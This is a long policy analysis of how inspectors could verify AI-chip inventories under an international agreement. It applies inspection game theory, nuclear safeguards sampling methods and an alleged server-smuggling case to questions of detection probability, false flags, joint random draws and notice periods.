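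The result changes if the owner may also stay honest. Suppose the owner loses half as much by forgoing the gain from cheating as by being caught. In the three-month game, the inspector's best schedule is then to visit in the first month with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. The inspector holds the visit back more often because an unused visit in the last month is enough to deter the owner from cheating. The general formula comes from Michael Maschler's work on the problem in the 1960s.

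*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models a cheater who can commit several violations, with the game ending the first time one is caught. Under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best random schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This matters because an inspector does not know about missed violations and so could not adjust for them.

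### Choosing the date

Detecting a diversion early in the year is worth more than detecting it late, and Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, scores the game by the time that passes before detection. In the game, a plant has one extra inspection during the year and a full stocktake at the end, which is certain to reveal any diversion. In the smallest case, the extra inspection can take place after four months or after eight. The table gives the number of months before the inspectors detect the diversion.

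| | Visit after 4 months | Visit after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating starts at the beginning of the year | 4 | 8 |
| Cheating starts just after the 4-month date | 8 | 4 |

If the operator knows the inspection date, it can always get eight months before detection. If the inspector chooses between two possible dates by coin toss, the operator gets six months on average whatever it does. With a hundred possible dates, the best random schedule cuts the expected delay to 37% of the year, about four and a half months, compared with six months for the best fixed date, the middle of the year. Under that schedule, the inspector never comes in roughly the last third of the year, because the year-end stocktake is close enough. For chips, a year-end check by sampling would be less certain than a full stocktake, so an inspectorate should probably keep some chance of a late visit.

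### What makes an owner comply

The detection probabilities in the sampling formulas, usually 90% or 95%, have so far looked like conventions. Game theory gives a way to judge them. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, supposes that a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if caught, compared with complying. When violations go undetected with probability β, cheating is worth dβ − b(1−β) on average. The state complies if that is negative, which means that the detection probability must exceed

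d / (b+d).

If the gain equals the loss, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter a state. A 90% chance deters a state whose gain is up to nine times its loss, and a 95% chance deters one whose gain is up to 19 times its loss. Tougher penalties can therefore replace some of the sampling. Nobody can measure the gain or loss from a forbidden AI model precisely, but the formula shows what ratio between them a negotiator is assuming when asking for 95%.

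Arms control officials have objected that this kind of analysis treats states as likely to cheat even after they have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that an analyst can show that compliance is a state's best choice only by working out what would happen if the state violated the treaty.

He also applies the method to ticket inspections on public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare f, and one who does not risks the fine b, so the chance of a check should be f/b. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, it would be 5%. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, and under the model the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines covered only about half of it. One reason Avenhaus suggests is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the checks began. Data-centre staff who hear of an inspection team's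 flight bookings would likewise be warned in advance.

An inspectorate can usually publish its plan as long as it keeps the draw secret. Avenhaus shows that, even if checks sometimes accuse an honest state, an inspector can bring about compliance by credibly announcing its strategy in advance, but not if both sides choose at the same time. Von Stengel finds the same for repeated inspections. If the inspector commits to the random schedule, the other side stays honest as long as inspections remain. A fixed yearly quota is therefore risky, because an owner who counts the visits has nothing to deter it after the last one. Deciding at random each week whether to visit avoids having a last visit.

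These results come from a literature that developed in response to arms-control treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into three phases. In the phase that began in 1985, the models had to deal with agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with the perceived failures of nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which by then also covered auditing and environmental monitoring. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the data may come from someone trying to deceive the tester.

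### When to look harder at suspicious sites

Avenhaus reports that when inspectors divide their effort among several strata, they should put more into those where cheaters gain more, and that cheaters concentrate there too. The gain depends on what a site offers, such as newer chips or faster connections. Suspicion about a site is different, because it may be wrong and the cheater may know about it.

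Suppose again that there are 100 sites, with all 1,000 altered chips at one of them, and that inspectors suspect ten sites. They triple the number of checks at those ten and offset the increase with fewer checks at the other 90.

| Total checks | Detection with equal checks everywhere | Detection if the chips are at a suspected site | Detection if they are elsewhere | How often the suspicion must be right to be worth acting on |
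|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | 90% | 49% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 60% | 21% | 13% |

With 30,000 checks, concentrating on the ten suspected sites helps only if there is at least about an even chance that the guilty site is among them. Coverage is already so good that extra checks there raise the chance of detection by at most five percentage points. With 3,000 checks, targeting helps if the inspectors' suspicion is slightly more reliable than a random guess, which would be right 10% of the time. Targeting therefore makes most sense for inspectorates with few staff, such as the export officers who visit a few foreign buyers of American chips.

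All this assumes that the cheater does not know which sites are under suspicion. If it does, it will use one of the other 90, and targeting will always lower the chance of detection. The safest arrangement is to sample every site at the fraction the threshold requires and then add targeted checks.

The same choice arises between countries. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) ask how an inspector with fixed resources should divide them among several independent parties, and how much inspection effort is needed to deter all of them. Hohzaki extends the problem to many countries and derives a plan for sending staff to their facilities.

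Suppose two countries each have 10 million chips and the threshold is 1,000. The first would gain about as much from cheating as it would lose if caught, so under Avenhaus's compliance rule, deterring it takes just over a 50% chance of detection, or about 6,900 checks. The second would gain 19 times what it would lose, so deterring it takes a 95% chance, or 29,900 checks. Setting the sample size separately for each country deters both with about 37,000 checks in total, while checking both at the higher rate takes nearly 60,000.

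Equal treatment may still be worth the loss of efficiency. Nobody can agree on how tempted each government is to cheat, and the one that gets four times as many inspections will take this as an accusation. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty as originally conceived stressed objectivity, and adopts a formal method for that reason. The two countries may also not act independently. If the more tempted one persuades the other to host its altered chips, the detection probability falls from 95% to 50%.

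### When several owners share one violation

Companies can cooperate in the same way, and a government could order them to. If 100 companies with 100,000 chips each secretly gave up ten, checking 299 chips at one company would have a 3% chance of finding that any were missing. Checking 299 at each of the 100 companies would have a 95% chance, the same as if one company owned all the chips and had given up 1,000.

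The collusion succeeds only if inspectors check too few owners or set each owner's sample to a separate standard. For example, a rule that aims to detect alteration of 1% of each owner's chips would require 2,990 checks in total for ten owners with a million chips each. If each owner gave up 100 chips, the chance of finding a gap would be 26%, because the rule doesn't account for the combined loss across owners.

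Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single owner. The inspectorate would set the violation threshold for the whole world, calculate one sampling fraction from it and apply that fraction everywhere.

Separate inspectorates can share the work. Suppose 1,000 altered chips are split evenly between two allied countries, and a different inspectorate checks 0.3% of the chips in each country. Each inspectorate has only a 78% chance of finding an altered chip, but the chance that at least one of them does is still 95%. They only have to check the same fraction of chips and tell each other what they find.

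Sharing results matters because each owner's part of a pooled violation looks innocent by itself. A company missing ten chips out of 100,000 can plausibly blame a clerical error or a faulty batch returned to the manufacturer. An inspectorate that closed each such case separately would find altered chips and still miss the violation, so it needs to compare small discrepancies across owners and ask where the missing chips went.

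Exempting small owners creates a similar gap. Inspecting only the five companies that hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity would be much easier, but it would leave the other 29% with no chance of being sampled. Out of a stock equivalent to 20 million H100s, the equivalent of nearly 6 million would go uninspected, more than a hundred times what a year-long training run the size of Grok 4 would need.

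## What if a check misses an altered chip or flags an honest one?

Inspectors catch a cheater only if their sample includes an altered chip and the check recognises it. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) calls the chances of these two events the selection probability and the identification probability. The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the identification probability, q, is 1. When q is lower, inspectors can sometimes make up for it by checking more chips, but no sample is large enough if every check fails for the same reason.

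### A check that works half the time

In the standard example, 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered. Suppose a check catches an altered chip only half the time, so q = 0.5.

The misses may be independent, as when a tired inspector overlooks about half of the broken seals. The chance that one check exposes the owner then falls from 1% to 0.5%, and a 95% chance of detection takes 598 checks instead of 299, because ln(0.05) / ln(1−0.005) = 597.7. An altered chip that the check misses looks intact to the inspector, so if a check catches a fraction q of altered chips, inspectors can replace M, the number of altered chips, with qM, and the sample grows by a factor of 1/q.

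Testing each chip twice is less efficient. Two independent tests catch 75% of altered chips, so inspectors would need to sample 398 chips and run 796 tests. Repeat testing makes sense mainly when reaching a chip costs much more than testing it.

Inspectors can miss a very small violation even if they check every chip, because the checks miss all M altered chips with probability (1−q)^M, where q is the chance that a check catches an altered chip. With q = 0.5 and four altered chips, that probability is 6%, so inspectors cannot reach a 95% chance of detection.

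The misses may instead have a common cause. Suppose the owner used one method on all 1,000 altered chips, and the check has a 50% chance of working against it. The check then catches either every altered chip in the sample or none of them, so the detection probability is 0.5 × (1−0.99^n), which never exceeds 50%.

| Chips checked | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if the check fails against the method as a whole |
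|---|---|---|
| 299 | 78% | 48% |
| 598 | 95% | 49.9% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| All 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The 50% in the last column reflects the inspectors' uncertainty about whether the method detects the alteration, and the owner may know more. An owner who can buy the same test equipment will test an altered chip first and cheat only if it passes. The detection probability is then zero for any sample size.

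Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, give nuclear inspectors a rule for instruments that can miss a defect. A larger sample can reach the detection goal only if the instrument's chance of detecting the defect is above that goal. The rule treats the instrument's errors as systematic, which is the more cautious assumption. For the standard example and a 95% goal, a check with a 98% chance of working against the owner's method needs about 350 chips, and one with a 96% chance needs about 450. If the chance is below 95%, inspectors need a better check.

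### How nuclear inspectors mix quick and precise measurements

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much nuclear material is missing. Joyce and colleagues define a gross defect as an item missing all or nearly all of its material, a partial defect as one missing part of it, and a bias defect as one missing only a small amount. Instruments that can detect a small loss are usually slow, so inspectors measure many items quickly and a few precisely.

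Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) work this out in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* for the pool of 2,500 used fuel bundles that Joyce and colleagues later modelled. Two of the instruments detect Cerenkov light, a glow that used fuel gives off under water. The times are for an experienced inspector.

| Instrument | Smallest loss it detects | Time per bundle |
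|---|---|---|
| Cerenkov viewer | All 96 rods (gross defect) | 3 seconds |
| Digital Cerenkov camera | About 30% of the rods (partial defect) | 1 minute |
| Gamma-ray scanner | One rod (bias defect) | 7 minutes |

The inspectors plan for the worst case at each level of precision so that they have a 90% chance of catching a state that takes the 384 rods it needs for one bomb's worth of plutonium.

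1. The state takes 28 rods from each of 14 bundles. Only the scanner can detect this, and reaching one of the 14 bundles takes 379 scans.
2. It takes 95 rods from each of five bundles. The camera and the scanner both detect this, and together they must cover 922 bundles, so the inspectors add 543 camera measurements.
3. It takes four whole bundles. All three instruments detect this and must cover 1,094 bundles between them, which leaves 172 for the viewer.

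The plan takes 53 hours of measuring, including 44 on the scanner. Scanning all 1,094 bundles would take 128 hours. Krieger and colleagues consider even 53 hours unrealistic. A 50% chance of detection takes 17 hours, with 121 scans, 203 camera measurements and 74 uses of the viewer.

The scanner needs to check so few bundles because a state that takes little from each bundle has to tamper with many of them. This doesn't necessarily hold for chips, because an owner who bypasses a chip's authentication circuit gains the use of the whole chip, just as it would by moving the chip to a secret site. If 1,000 chips are enough for the violation, the owner has to tamper with or move 1,000 either way, so the precise check needs a sample of 298 chips, the same as the crude one.

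Inspectors can do fewer detailed checks, as the IAEA does, only when a subtle alteration yields less computing per chip. If modified firmware hides a quarter of each chip's working time, the owner must alter 4,000 chips to gain the computing of 1,000, and 74 firmware checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could then read the serial numbers of 224 more chips to reach the 298 needed to check for missing chips.

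### Five checks for a chip

Inspectors could combine five checks, from the crudest to the most precise.

| Check | What it should catch | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the serial number | An empty slot or the wrong chip | A dummy with the right label |
| Powered-on identity test | Dummies and weaker chips | A dummy that relays questions to the real chip |
| Firmware measurement | Old or unapproved firmware | A bypassed authentication circuit |
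| Seal inspection | An opened package or server | Undetectable resealing |
| Laboratory imaging | Changed circuits | Altering only a few chips |

In a powered-on identity test, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns the number signed with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it. The inspector can also run a demanding calculation that a weaker chip could not finish in time. The inspector disconnects the server from the network first so that a dummy cannot relay the test to the real chip in another building.

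To measure firmware, the inspector compares a hash of the running firmware with the hash of the approved version. The result is reliable only if the hardware that computes the hash is intact. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the same problem with circuits that designers add to a chip to reveal tampering, since a malicious manufacturer can alter those circuits too.

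Laboratory imaging checks a chip without relying on anything the chip reports. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope or ion beam, and compare the pictures with those of a chip known to be good. *Two Countermeasures* notes that imaging the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer, so laboratories can examine only a few chips. Imaging also destroys the chip.

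How much a small sample can reveal depends on who altered the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors confirm that a small number of randomly chosen new chips match the agreed design. That can work against a hidden switch in the design, because every chip would contain it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a factory that alters only part of a batch, and warns that destroying a few chips cannot then show that the rest are unaltered. If five chips in a batch of 100 are altered, cutting open three chips chosen at random has a 14% chance of finding an altered one. In the standard example, where the owner has altered 1% of the chips, imaging 20 has only an 18% chance.

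Nobody seems to have published how often any of these five checks misses altered AI accelerators or flags intact ones. There seem to be no timing studies either, and Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is an assumption. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to periodic data-centre inspections. They may well be right about getting inspectors to the chips, but their view doesn't give a value for q.

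### Measuring q before relying on it

Nuclear inspectors have had to replace assumptions about their instruments with measurements. They usually assume that an instrument's errors follow a normal distribution. For *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, researchers from the IAEA and American laboratories removed plates from research-reactor fuel elements and recorded how an HM-5, a detector that inspectors use, responded. They then simulated an inspection using the measured response curve instead of the assumed one. Joyce and colleagues add that whether a measurement identifies a defect can depend on the inspector's judgement.

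An inspectorate for chips could do something similar with a red team, a group of engineers who alter chips and mix them with intact ones. The inspectors would examine the mixture without knowing which chips were altered. The Rule of Three gives the size of the trial. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 95% of altered chips, the inspectors must catch 59 out of 59. To show with the same confidence that it flags fewer than one intact chip in 1,000, they must examine about 3,000 intact chips without flagging any.

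Such a trial measures q only for the methods the red team thought of. Krieger and colleagues' work has a similar limit because it leaves out the case where a state replaces fuel rods with dummies that give a similar signal.

### Replicas with serial numbers

US prosecutors allege that smugglers used dummies against an identity check on AI servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an indictment unsealed in March 2026 accuses three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro of sending servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

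The prosecutors say the defendants filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China. The manufacturer's own auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Department of Commerce visit, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that visit, one defendant and a broker allegedly put labels and serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

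The Department of Justice states that every fact in the indictment is an allegation. AsiaOne reports that a contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Constantin reports that the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant has not appeared in court (*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in a statement that the alleged conduct broke company policy (Gerut, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, 2026).

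Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 replica servers that don't work, each labeled with the serial number listed in the register. An inspector who read all 1,000 labels would find nothing wrong, so the label check has q = 0 for these replicas and a larger sample doesn't help. Switching on any one server would show that it is a replica. If half the servers were real, switching on five at random would find at least one replica 97% of the time.

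A person can also be a common cause of failure. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports that, according to the indictment, one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped manage access during audits. Suppose one inspector in ten would pass anything. If one inspector does all the checks, the chance of detection can't exceed 90%, however many chips are checked. If two inspectors, chosen independently, each check a separate sample, the limit rises to 99%.

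### False flags on intact chips

A check can also flag a chip that nobody has altered. An inspector may misread a number, a worn-out server may not start, or a technician may have broken a seal during an ordinary repair. If each check wrongly flags an intact chip with probability a, n checks of an honest owner's chips produce at least one false flag with probability 1−(1−a)^n.

If each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging an intact chip, 300 checks have a 26% chance of at least one false flag, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance. The IAEA's goal was less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Meeting that goal would require a false-flag rate below about 0.017% per check for 300 checks, or about 0.0017% for 3,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.0017% would take a trial of about 176,000 intact chips.

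When a check relies on a measurement, inspectors can miss fewer altered chips if they accept flagging more honest ones, and vice versa. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) describes how the IAEA compares the operator's reported value for each item with the measured one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm and inspectors investigate the item further.

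Suppose inspectors time a standard calculation on each chip, and altered chips run slower than intact ones by three standard deviations of the measurement error. In the table, the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors want a 95% chance of flagging at least one altered chip.

| Flag a chip if it is slower than expected by | Altered chips caught (q) | Intact chips flagged | Checks needed | Expected false flags |
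|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 50% | 0.13% | 598 | 0.8 |
| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 2.3% | 355 | 8 |

The lower threshold saves about 240 checks but produces eight false flags instead of about one. The higher threshold is faster overall if following up a flag takes more than about 34 times as long as a check.

An owner could also keep every chip just inside the threshold. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses plans that add a test on the whole stratum to the usual tests on single items. The equivalent for chips would be to test whether a site's chips are slower on average than they should be, even if none is slow enough to raise an alarm by itself.

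A single flag can make cheating less likely. In the earlier example, an owner has a 10% prior chance of having altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips. The inspectors check 298 chips with a test that catches every altered chip and wrongly flags 0.1% of intact ones. Exactly one flag lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to about 6%, because a cheater would produce about three flags on average. Three flags would raise it to 88%. These figures apply before anyone examines the flagged chips more closely.

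### Allowing a set number of failures

Factories deal with false alarms by setting an acceptance number, the most failures a shipment can have and still pass. If more failures are allowed, more chips must be checked to keep the same chance of catching a cheater. The table again assumes a 1% threshold, a 95% detection probability and a false-flag rate of 0.1%.

| Flags allowed | Chips to check | Chance that an honest owner fails |
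|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |
| 3 | 773 | 1% |

Roughly doubling the sample and allowing two flags cuts the chance of wrongly failing an honest owner from one in four to about one in 40, but it makes small violations harder to catch. If there are no false flags, an owner with 100 altered chips passes the two-flag plan 97% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-flag plan.

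Inspectors can save some of the extra work by taking a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary of industrial engineering, lists this method as double sampling inspection. Suppose the inspectors check 350 chips. The owner passes if none are flagged and fails if three or more are. If one or two are flagged, the inspectors check another 350 chips, and the owner passes if the two samples together contain no more than two flags. An owner with 1% of its chips altered passes 4.9% of the time, and an honest one fails 3% of the time. Inspectors check about 450 of an honest owner's chips on average, compared with 628 in a single sample with similar error rates.

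The second sample is consistent with the IPPC's ban on repeating a draw in the hope of a better result, because both sides agree on the rule before the first draw and flags from the first sample still count after the second.

### Resolving a flag

Acceptance numbers suit factories, where buyers expect and tolerate a few bad parts. A chip agreement could instead allow no confirmed violations and use a more precise check to decide which flags are real. For example, the inspector can run the powered-on identity test if a serial number doesn't match, and a laboratory can examine the package if a seal is broken.

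Suppose the quick check flags 0.1% of intact chips and the follow-up wrongly confirms 1% of those flags, independently of the first error. Then 3,000 checks of an honest owner's chips have a 95% chance of producing at least one false flag, but only a 3% chance of producing a false confirmation. If the follow-up recognises 98% of the altered chips that reach it, the overall q falls by 2%, and about 2% more checks would make up for it.

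Repeating the quick check removes random errors such as a misread digit, but a seal that a technician broke during a repair will still be broken the second time. The inspectors then need the owner's repair records, which should date from before the draw so that the owner can't write them after learning of a flag. The manufacturer's records of returned and replaced chips would be a useful cross-check because the owner does not control them.

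Inspectors should photograph a flagged chip, record its state, and seal it or take it away, because the owner could otherwise swap it or update its firmware before the follow-up test. They also need a rule for flags that nobody can resolve, for instance because the chip no longer starts. If such flags lapsed, a cheater would have a reason to damage its altered chips after the draw. An agreement could count each unresolved flag as a failure and set a small acceptance number for these cases alone.

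An owner might also create false flags on purpose. If it broke the seals on thousands of intact chips and blamed careless technicians, inspectors might stop treating a broken seal as suspicious. The red-team trial gives the rate of false flags under controlled conditions, and records from other owners would show how much ordinary repairs add to it. A site with ten times the combined rate deserves a closer look, even if every flag has an innocent explanation.

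## What must be true of the list, the draw and the timing?

The sample sizes calculated so far are valid only if every altered chip is on the declared list, neither side can influence the draw, and each chip is in the same state when it is checked as it was before the owner learned of the draw. Inspectors need a rule to ensure that each condition is met, because a larger sample only sometimes makes up for a condition that fails.

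### Altered chips that are not on the list

If a share u of the M altered chips is missing from the list, the sample can include only the other (1−u)M. When the sample is a small part of the stock, the number of checks needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1−u). The table assumes 100,000 listed chips and 1,000 altered ones, some of which may be unlisted.

| Share of altered chips off the list (u) | Altered chips the sample can reach | Chance that 298 checks find at least one | Checks needed for 95% |
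|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 95% | 298 |
| 25% | 750 | 89% | 398 |
| 50% | 500 | 78% | 596 |
| 90% | 100 | 26% | 2,950 |
| 99% | 10 | 3% | 25,886 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

Doubling the sample makes up for half the altered chips being missing from the list, but if all of them are missing, inspectors could check every listed chip and find nothing wrong.

Nuclear history suggests u could be high. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Good inspection of declared chips would probably also push a cheater towards undeclared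 ones, so an inspectorate should put much of its effort into the list.

### From the list to the floor and back

Baker distinguishes two kinds of inspection. In a diversion detection inspection, inspectors draw serial numbers from the owner's list and ask to see those chips, to find any that are missing. In an undeclared item inspection, they pick chips in the building and check their serial numbers against the list, to find any that the owner left off.

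Inspectors need to draw samples from both the list and the floor, because a draw from the list cannot select an unlisted chip and a draw from the floor cannot select a missing one. The same formulas give the sample size for each draw. If 1,000 unlisted chips are among 100,000 listed ones, checking 301 chips drawn at random from the floor gives a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. Inspectors should make the floor draw from a plan of rooms, racks and slots that they have verified themselves, because they are testing the owner's list. They can also count every chip, but a count checks only the total, so they still have to look up serial numbers.

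The floor draw has to cover the whole building. Baker suggests that inspectors look for chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, using detection equipment or unattended cameras if necessary. Inspectors would find hidden rooms by comparing the building with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors already do. They would also watch the exits so that nobody could carry chips out of a room before inspectors reached it.

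### Production records

Floor checks cannot find chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. To detect those chips, inspectors need to know how many exist in total. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge chips. Baker suggests measuring output on the chipmaking machines, monitoring purchases of materials and checking what leaves the site. If each new chip goes on the register at the factory, its first owner cannot leave it off.

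After that, the register must record what happens to each chip. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from an American think tank, proposes that owners report every chip they resell, lose or destroy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last registered holder responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each seller a reason to make sure the buyer registers. Reports of destruction need their own check, because a chip reported as scrapped drops out of every later draw. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete.

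Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number listed or destroyed. The records would have to be accurate to 0.005% to reveal 1,000 missing chips out of 20 million, and to 0.08% to reveal the 16,000 H100s needed for a year-long run the size of Grok 4. This seems achievable for new chips because, unlike uranium powder, they can be counted individually and have serial numbers.

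The list is much harder to compile for chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of existing chips. US export records fill only part of the gap because they show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site now (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). An exception is a group of overseas data centres with advance US approval, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

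If 1% of a stock of 20 million H100s were never registered, there would be 200,000 unlisted chips, at least five times as many as the year-long run would need. As the stock grows, these chips become a smaller share of it, but they can still do the same amount of computing. An agreement would therefore probably need a grace period in which owners could register old chips without penalty.

### Fixing the list before the draw

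The owner must not be able to edit the list after learning which chips the inspectors want. Some nuclear fuel plants have solved this problem with a "mailbox", which Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) describe in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*. Every day, the operator enters the state of the plant into a tamper-resistant computer. Inspectors arrive on random days, open the mailbox and verify that day's entries. A data centre could file the serial number, position and status of every chip in the same way.

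Some owners will not want to reveal so much about chips that are not drawn for inspection. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes a solution for declarations about nuclear weapons. Each side hands over a hash of every entry and later opens only the entries that an inspection requires. The hash hides the entry until then and prevents the owner from changing it. It also covers a random number from an outside party, which proves that the owner prepared the entry after receiving that number. If inspectors became interested in a site with no entry, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was happening there.

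### A draw that neither side can steer

The draw needs protection as much as the list does. An owner who could predict which chips would be drawn would only have to keep those chips ready for inspection. If the inspectors made the draw alone, the owner could suspect them of picking its most sensitive servers.

In *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a joint draw in which a country and an outside verifier select the firms to inspect. Applied to chips, it would work as follows.

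1. The owner supplies a complete numbered list of L chips.
2. The inspectors and the owner each choose a secret random number and give the other side a commitment, a coded version that hides the number but fixes it.
3. Once both sides have the other's commitment, they reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against the commitment.
4. They add the two numbers and divide by L. The remainder is the position of the selected chip on the list.
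5. They remove that chip from the list and repeat the procedure until the sample is complete.

Suppose the list has 100,000 chips, the inspectors chose 61,374 and the owner chose 82,905. The sum is 144,279, which is past the end of the list, so they subtract 100,000 and check chip 44,279. Both sides have to commit to their numbers before either is revealed, because otherwise the side that went second could choose any chip it liked. The result is then random as long as at least one side chose its number at random, so neither has to trust the other.

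Li and colleagues build their commitments from elliptic curves. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes a simpler version, in which each side joins its number to a random string and publishes a hash of the result. Without the string, a computer could hash all 100,000 possible numbers in moments and see which one matched.

The side that sees both numbers first can still refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the result. If the two sides then started again, an owner who had refused would get a second draw, which nearly doubles a cheater's chance of passing. An owner's refusal to reveal should therefore count as a failed inspection.

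The joint draw also lets inspectors control when the owner learns the result. If each site has its own sample, both sides can commit to their numbers in advance and reveal them only when the inspectors arrive. Until then, nobody, including the inspectors, knows which chips they will check.

### Chips the owner cannot produce

Sometimes an owner will say that a selected chip is unavailable. If inspectors then accept another chip of the owner's choice, or excuse the missing chip without a replacement, an owner with altered chips would never have to show one.

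Capping the number of excuses helps less than it might seem to. The table is for 298 checks among 100,000 chips, 1,000 of which are altered, with an owner who uses excuses only for altered chips.

| Chips the owner may leave out | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 3% |

Excusing three chips, about 1% of the sample, cuts the detection probability from 95% to 35%, because a sample of this size contains only about three altered chips on average. Excusing one chip weakens the sample as much as allowing one failure, so keeping a 95% detection probability would again take 473 checks.

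Honest owners will sometimes have a chip away for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. CNAS had estimated a failure rate of about 5% a year in intensive use. If a repair takes two weeks, a sample of 298 would include at least one chip under repair 5% of the time at the lower rate and 44% of the time at the higher one. This is too often to treat every absence as a violation.

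Chips away for repair stay in the draw. When a chip leaves, the owner records the repair and where it will take place in the mailbox, and if the chip is drawn, inspectors check it at the workshop. A chip that the owner can't produce by a fixed deadline counts as a failure. CNAS suggests following up such failures by investigating the current and previous owners, visiting the owner's facilities or temporarily blocking further purchases.

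Owners may also refuse access for security reasons. Nuclear agreements allow for "managed access", where the state and the IAEA arrange a visit that protects sensitive information but still resolves the inspectors' question. A security objection could likewise change how inspectors check a chip while the chip stays in the sample.

If an owner refuses access to a whole site, inspectors cannot leave it out and report a 95% detection probability for the rest, because a cheater would refuse access to the site holding its altered chips. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) warns that the longer it cannot verify declared stocks of nuclear material, the greater the risk that it can give no assurance about them. A chip inspectorate should withhold a clean result until it gets access, and the agreement should say how long a refusal can last before it counts as a violation.

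### Between the notice and the check

An owner that receives notice of an inspection may have time to undo an alteration, so the notice must be shorter than the time needed to undo it. Nuclear agreements set several notice periods, and Avellar and Grunewald propose one for chips that owners would mail to an inspection office.

| Inspection | Notice |
|---|---|
| Routine IAEA visit, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | At least 24 hours |
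| Other routine IAEA visits | One week |
| Some of the IAEA's routine visits | None |
| Extra IAEA access to a location | At least 24 hours |
| Extra IAEA access to another part of a site during a visit | Usually two hours |
| Centrifuge halls in uranium enrichment plants | Up to two hours |
| Proposed return of a chip by post | 24–48 hours to ship it |

The postal deadline works for export controls because the question is whether a chip has left the country. CNAS reasons that an owner could not bring a chip back from China or Russia and post it in time without a high risk of discovery. The deadline shows which country a chip was in but not which building, so it would do little to reveal a secret site in the same country. To detect one, inspectors have to visit the declared address, preferably with no more than a few hours' notice.

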